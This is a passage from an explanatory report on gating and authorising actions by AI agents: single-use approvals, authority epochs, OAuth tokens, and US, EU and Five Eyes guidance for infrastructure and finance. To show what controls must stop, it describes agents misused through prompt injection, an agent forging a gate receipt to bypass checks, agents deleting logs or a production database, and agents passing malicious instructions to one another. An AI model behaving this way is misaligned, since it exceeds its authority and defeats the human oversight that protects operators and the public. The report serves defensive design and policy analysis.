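Keeping the gate's facts current is probably the hardest of these in practice. ZeroGate compares the pass with a local record, and if both are out of date, they still match. Wang says explicitly that the software doesn't solve this problem.

The controlled tests went as intended. When eight processes tried to use the same pass, one succeeded. When eight different passes competed for a quota of three, the gate admitted three and refused five. Each scenario ran only once, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails. An earlier version read the clock before waiting for access to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang fixed this bug and repeated the tests.

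Wang also wrote test cases to find out which checks matter. With all the checks in place, the gate let through none of the 1,360 requests it was meant to refuse.

| Checks applied | Bad requests allowed, out of 1,360 |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| All except the match with the exact action | 140 |
| All except whether the facts are current | 240 |
| Only the match with the exact action | 1,200 |
| Only the type of operation and the resource | 1,300 |

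The last row resembles a standing permission. These numbers depend on which cases Wang chose to write, so they aren't estimates of how often real attacks would succeed. They do show that matching the exact action is not enough, because most of the bad requests were wrong in some other way.

A single-use approval does not guarantee that an action happens exactly once, which matters for payments. Wang stopped a process after the gate had marked the approval as used but before the request went out, so the file was never created. The reverse can also happen if a bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost. If the agent then obtains a new approval and tries again, the supplier gets paid twice, although each approval was used only once. The agent should instead repeat the original request with the same reference number, and the bank should recognise the duplicate. The payments company Stripe,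 for example, offers its customers such a reference.

### When the evidence about an agent changes

A grant can also become outdated as people learn more about the agent. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority as the evidence for trusting it changes. This single-author preprint from November 2026 also hasn't been independently replicated.

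Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. Suppose a firm has tested a trading agent only in calm markets. If prices start to swing, the test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the firm has less reason to trust the agent. The system reduces the agent's limits, although nobody has changed the agent or the policy. If conditions improve, the system can raise the limits again, but never above a ceiling set by the person responsible. A change to the agent's own instructions or memory can also trigger a review.

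Each time the limits change, the system adds one to a version number called the authority epoch. Every approval records the epoch at the time of issue. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $1 million in calm markets and $100,000 in turbulent ones. The system approves a $400,000 order in epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, the market becomes turbulent, so the limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the gate, the gate rejects it because its approval is from epoch 41.

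The gate would also refuse a queued order for $50,000, which is within the new limit, until the system approves it again. This is simple and safe for new purchases, but many orders would need a new approval just when the market is moving fastest. Orders that would reduce the firm's risk probably need an exception, as with trading limits.

The method also requires someone to list in advance which evidence relies on which conditions. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed calm markets, turbulence will not invalidate an approval based on them. The gap between check and use closes completely only if the system that carries out the order checks the epoch in the same step. An outside broker normally cannot do this, so an order can still become out of date after it leaves the firm.

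Shajari tested the approach with a simulated broker, where the gate rejected out-of-date orders and the agent's authority fell and recovered as intended. The tests don't show whether such a system would detect the right changes in a real market, or do so in time.

### Who should hold the credential

All of these designs fail if the agent can act without a grant. In ZeroGate's test system, the storage service accepts requests from anyone who has the right credential, and it doesn't independently verify the receipt from the gate. This was acceptable in the test because a trusted program held the credential. Wang points out that an agent with free access to the credential could invent a receipt and skip the gate.

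Developers disagree about how to deal with this. One approach uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give one app access to their account with another. The person agrees to a list of permissions, and the app receives an access token that it presents with each request. Developers can treat an agent as another app with its own token. The alternative is a separate component that holds the credentials and checks each request before acting for the agent.

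OAuth has practical advantages over a separate component. Thousands of services already accept its tokens, and each service can enforce the permissions itself. If a separate component fails, every agent that relies on it stops working. The component is also an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over gets all the credentials at once.

The main argument against giving the agent a token is that a misled agent can use whatever it holds. Some OAuth extensions tie a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. This doesn't help against prompt injection, because the misled agent has the key too. The deletion at PocketOS shows the same danger, although it involved no injection.

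The disagreement is partly about how much the token allows. A token that permits only one payment of $1,840 to Harlow's account within the next five minutes is in effect an execution grant, so the agent can safely hold it. In AP2 the agent holds a signing key, but when the user is absent it cannot use the key to make a purchase without an open mandate, and other companies check the limits.

An agent whose access tokens expire after five minutes can still have standing permission to act. Many OAuth apps also hold a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens for weeks or months without asking the person again. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, the stronger design gives the agent single-use grants but keeps the power to issue them somewhere the agent can't reach.

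### What a valid signature leaves open

A mandate's signature shows that a particular key signed particular data. It doesn't show what the user saw, because the screen can display something different from the data being signed, as it did for Bybit's signers. The claim in AP2's specification that the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw" is therefore too strong.

AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key, instead of the user's, after the user has agreed. The same company may run the trusted surface. If a user then complains that she never agreed to a purchase, the main evidence that she did comes from the company she is complaining about.

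A signature also doesn't show that the person understood the approval. An approval to buy one pair of shoes for up to $99.99 is easy to understand, but a mandate that lists twelve shops and allows monthly purchases within a yearly budget is harder. Someone who signs several of these a day is likely to develop confirmation fatigue.

Finally, an approval can be genuine and well understood but still unwise. The agent may have recommended the shoes because of reviews that the seller planted, or another shop may have been selling them for $70. Every check in the table above would still pass. In a dispute, the mandates help establish who approved what, but the specification leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

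## What authorities ask of AI in critical infrastructure

Governments have published plenty of advice on controlling AI in power grids, factories and offices, but little of it is binding. The binding rules are mostly older, and few mention AI. A utility that installs an AI tool has to work out which of its existing duties cover the tool and decide how much of the advice to follow.

### AI in operational technology

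In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The lead authors were CISA and Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate.

The authorities set out four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, check that AI suits the job better than an established method, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Most of the advice on gates comes under the fourth.

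The agencies distinguish between language models and the simpler predictive models that some industrial controllers already run, for example to detect faults. Language models typically run in a company's business systems and use data exported from the plant. The document's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent facts and may be too unreliable. Safety here means preventing physical harm. For example, a language model may draft a maintenance plan but should not decide whether a pressure of 14 bar is too high for a vessel.

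The agencies also write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, so the people running a plant can't blame its software for an accident. They don't specify which humans, but they advise the operator, the AI vendor and the equipment supplier to agree on their responsibilities in advance.

The agencies are less strict about direct control. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. But they also say that systems in which AI changes the control logic itself should have safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person can intervene. If the AI performs badly, the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

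The agencies prefer a "push-based" design to keep AI separate from the plant:

1. The plant sends readings out to the AI system, ideally over a one-way link.
2. The AI analyses them outside the plant's network and makes a recommendation.
3. Engineers consider the recommendation under the plant's usual procedure for changes.

An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no permanent connection into the plant. This only works for AI that gives advice, because an AI system that sends commands needs a path back into the plant, which an attacker could also use.

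The agencies' worked example is an advisory system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk they list is that staff might replace a part too early. Such a system is easy to supervise because engineers have weeks to question its advice. The agencies don't work through an example of a tool that adjusts generators every few minutes, which is much harder to supervise.

All of this is voluntary. The document states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing ones.

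### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents in any organisation. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published it in May. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of given to an agent.

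The guidance sorts the risks into five classes and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Class of risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and approves payments with the agent's broad permissions |
| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on a stored authorisation, which gives an attacker access to account functions |
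| Behaviour | A user outside the IT team asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Agents accept each other's false outputs, and one of them picks a malicious tool that spreads instructions to the rest |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

Some of these problems are old. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about stored authorisations in 1975. The first and third scenarios are versions of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using permissions that they don't have. Microsoft's combined identity would stop the agent from deleting the logs, because the agent could do no more than the person asking.

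For privileges, the agencies recommend that

- each agent has its own identity and cryptographic keys, and a registry lists all approved agents;
- a central policy engine checks every request when the agent makes it, and not only when the agent starts up;
- high-impact actions need credentials issued for the occasion; and
- no agent can change its own permissions.

These measures come close to an execution grant. The agencies also recommend signing commands, but they don't explicitly ask for a single-use approval that matches every parameter of an action.

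The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's consent. Examples of such actions are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The agencies also want a person to review requests to delete logs before they are carried out.

The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Approval by agents alone is a weak safeguard unless the agents make different mistakes, and the guidance includes no test of whether they are independent enough.

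The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks also conflicts somewhat with the detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. The approvals are probably meant for an agent that drifts from a harmless job into a dangerous one, which the agencies explicitly want to prevent. If so, following the guidance would mean not letting an agent run generators at all, even with a person approving each command.

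The agencies say that current tests of agents are so sensitive to small changes that reliable validation is nearly impossible. They therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversible actions and containment over efficiency.

Government work on AI agents' identities is at an early stage. IT Brew reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, released a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents in February 2026 and promised further resources. David Soto, head of security at the firm Trellix, described the government's efforts as "barely starting".

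### What binds a US grid operator

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity. FERC describes them as results-based, meaning they set goals without specifying a technology, so they can apply to an AI tool without mentioning AI.

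A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) identifies three standards that AI systems must meet if they interact with operational technology.

| Standard | Subject | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 | Electronic security perimeter | The utility controls the tool's connections into the protected network |
| CIP-007 | System security management | The utility manages accounts, security patches and logs |
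| CIP-010 | Configuration change management | The utility authorises changes and checks their effect on security |

The third may be the hardest to apply. If a vendor updates its model every month, and the model is part of a system that the standard covers, the utility has to treat each update as a change to that system. The article warns that this may be difficult when models change often. It is less clear whether a new instruction in the model's prompt counts as a change, although it could alter the tool's behaviour just as much.

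These standards control who and what can reach the equipment, but they don't test whether a particular command is sensible. If an AI tool has an authorised connection and account, its order to open the wrong breaker could pass every CIP check.

The utility would still be responsible for the result, because other NERC standards require it to keep the grid within operating limits. Penalties can apply to unintentional violations too. The article on Mondaq leaves open whether a violation caused by AI brings the same exposure as one caused by a person. The exposure is probably no smaller, since the duties fall on the company either way. NERC's standard PER-003 requires certified human operators at the desks that run the grid in real time, but it does not require them to approve every automatic command.

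The CIP rules are also much lighter for smaller sites. FERC notes that most of the grid's cyber systems are classed as low impact and face fewer requirements. A coordinated attack on many of these sites could do far more harm than an attack on one. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a revised standard to reduce this risk.

A second order, from FERC (2026), updated the CIP standards so that utilities can securely use new technologies, including virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. Several of the new provisions apply only "per system capability", and utilities would decide when to use this exception. FERC told NERC to write clear criteria for using it. These could matter for AI, because without them a utility might buy a tool that can't meet a requirement and then claim the exception.

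Many language models run in a vendor's cloud, which the existing standards were not designed for. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of more flexible standards for cloud and third-party systems. In April 2026 NERC was still exploring the idea.

NERC has considered AI mainly as one security risk among many. In January 2026 it released a review of how well the CIP standards address new risks (Georgoulis, 2026, *CIP Roadmap*). *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a NERC presentation from July, reports an industry survey that ranked 21 risks. Attacks on AI tools came 18th, and supply chain attacks came first. The ranking is rough because there were only 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The survey covers attacks on AI but not mistakes by AI.

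Buchanan lists changes to the standards, none of which is specific to AI. One would require a second login factor for people who connect remotely to low-impact systems. The Polish attackers exploited the lack of a second factor, so this requirement may currently do more for the grid's security than a rule about AI would.

State regulators have done even less. According to the same Mondaq article, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026. Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI for forecasting, procurement and planning.

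### Energy uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike the US standards, regulates AI by name. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. The list includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the electricity, gas, heating or water supply.

Whether an energy system is high-risk therefore depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". A model that shuts down a gas pipeline when pressure rises is almost certainly a safety component, while a model that forecasts demand for the sales department is not. It is less clear whether the term covers tools for dispatch, which means deciding how much power each generator produces. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad dispatch decision could do that. But the Act's introductory text says that safety components of critical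 infrastructure protect it and are not necessary for it to function. A grid can't function without dispatch, which suggests that an ordinary dispatch tool is not a safety component.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
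- ignore or override the output; and
- stop the system safely.

The company that uses the system must assign people with the right training and authority to supervise it. The Act allows an energy system to act without a person approving each action in advance, as long as people can supervise it effectively and stop it. This is weaker protection than prior approval when an action takes effect in seconds and is hard to reverse.

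These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, which include energy. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

### Agents that trade or pay

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that an agent might act without a person's approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give it. It suggested that firms restrict agents' behaviour, track their actions and consider where a person should be involved. The report created no new duties, because FINRA regards its rules as applying whatever technology a firm uses.

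The Market Access Rule already covers an AI agent's orders. In Europe, neither ESMA's briefing nor the FCA's review added binding rules, so an agent that chooses an order's price or timing falls under the existing requirements for algorithmic trading.

FERC's Anti-Manipulation Rule prohibits fraud in electricity markets. According to the article on Mondaq, generators with similar AI models could coordinate their bids unintentionally. Regulators might then suspect collusion even if there was no agreement. The rule requires intent or recklessness, so accidental coordination may not break it, but a company that ignored repeated warnings about its model would have a weaker defence.

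The Five Eyes scenario of the procurement agent is about preventing payments to the wrong account, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes one.

### Whether a person must approve everything

Officials at a conference in Washington in October disagreed about how much human approval is practical (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with reduced staff could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to give AI agents minimal privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

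Neither official gave measurements in MeriTalk's account, but a rough calculation supports Rojas's point. Suppose an agency has 50 agents that each take 200 actions a day. If a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each of the 10,000 actions, the reviews take 83 hours a day, which is enough work for more than ten full-time staff. Thirty seconds is also too short to check much. People at Citigroup and Bybit had far fewer transactions to review and still approved disastrous ones.

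The deletion at PocketOS supports Phogat's argument. Monitoring would have recorded the deletion, which took nine seconds, but could hardly have stopped it. A request for confirmation might have stopped it, because someone expecting routine work in a test environment would have had good reason to refuse a command to delete the main database. Staff at the New York Fed also helped stop most of the theft from Bangladesh Bank.

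Rojas's alternative also needs people to respond to what the monitoring finds. At Knight and Citigroup, nobody acted on the warnings in time. The narrow permissions he proposes are stronger than the monitoring because they work even when nobody is watching.

The official guidance supports a position between the two, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for prior approval of high-impact actions rather than every action. If 1% of the agency's 10,000 daily actions are high-impact, two people could spend ten minutes on each. The agency would need far fewer reviewers, and each review would be 20 times as long. But this works only if the agency classifies actions correctly, because nobody would review a dangerous action labelled low-impact.

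A person also can't approve actions that have to happen within a second, such as disconnecting a short circuit. The grid already relies on simple automatic equipment for these, and there is no need to replace it with an AI agent.

MeriTalk also quotes Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, who wants controls outside the model and a kill switch that the employees responsible for each agent can use. His company sells security products, but Phogat and Rojas could both accept this advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended in July that organisations have ways to halt their agents.

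### Testing a dispatch tool against the texts

Suppose a US grid operator installs an AI dispatch tool based on a language model. Every five minutes the tool reads the demand forecast and the power flows on the lines, decides how much each generator should produce, and sends the settings to the control system. The model runs in the vendor's cloud. The control system is important enough for the full CIP standards to apply. The last column shows what would change if a European operator used the same tool and the AI Act classed it as high-risk.

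| Gate | NERC standards | Official guidance | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled network access | Required | Recommended, preferably with data flowing only outwards | General duty of cybersecurity |
| Authorisation of software changes | Required | Recommended | New assessment after a substantial change |
| Separate identity and minimal permissions for the tool | Access control required, agent identity left open | Recommended | Left open |
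| A person's approval before high-impact commands | Left open | Recommended | Left open, but people must be able to intervene |
| A way for people to stop the tool | Left open | Recommended | Required |
| Simulation of each command | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Single-use approval of the exact command | Left open | Partly recommended, through signed commands and temporary credentials | Left open |

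At 14:05 the tool lowers one generator by 40 MW and raises another by 40 MW, which overloads a line. The connection is authorised, the account is valid and the utility has approved the current version of the model. The utility has met its CIP duties, and none of them stops the command. The utility may have broken the rules on operating limits, but those rules apply to the command's result. A careful utility would simulate the command first, but none of these texts specifically requires this.

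The tool conflicts with much of the guidance. It is a language model with direct control of equipment, it needs a connection into the plant's network, and its task is not low-risk. The utility could limit the tool to making suggestions, which a certified operator would enter. This would follow the December guidance fairly well, but the operator would have to consider 288 suggestions a day and would probably soon stop checking them closely.

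The utility could instead let the tool change each generator's output by up to 5 MW without approval and require approval for anything larger. The operator would see fewer requests and could examine each one properly. As with trading limits, the utility would also need to cap the total change over an hour and across all generators. The guidance leaves the choice of limits to the utility.
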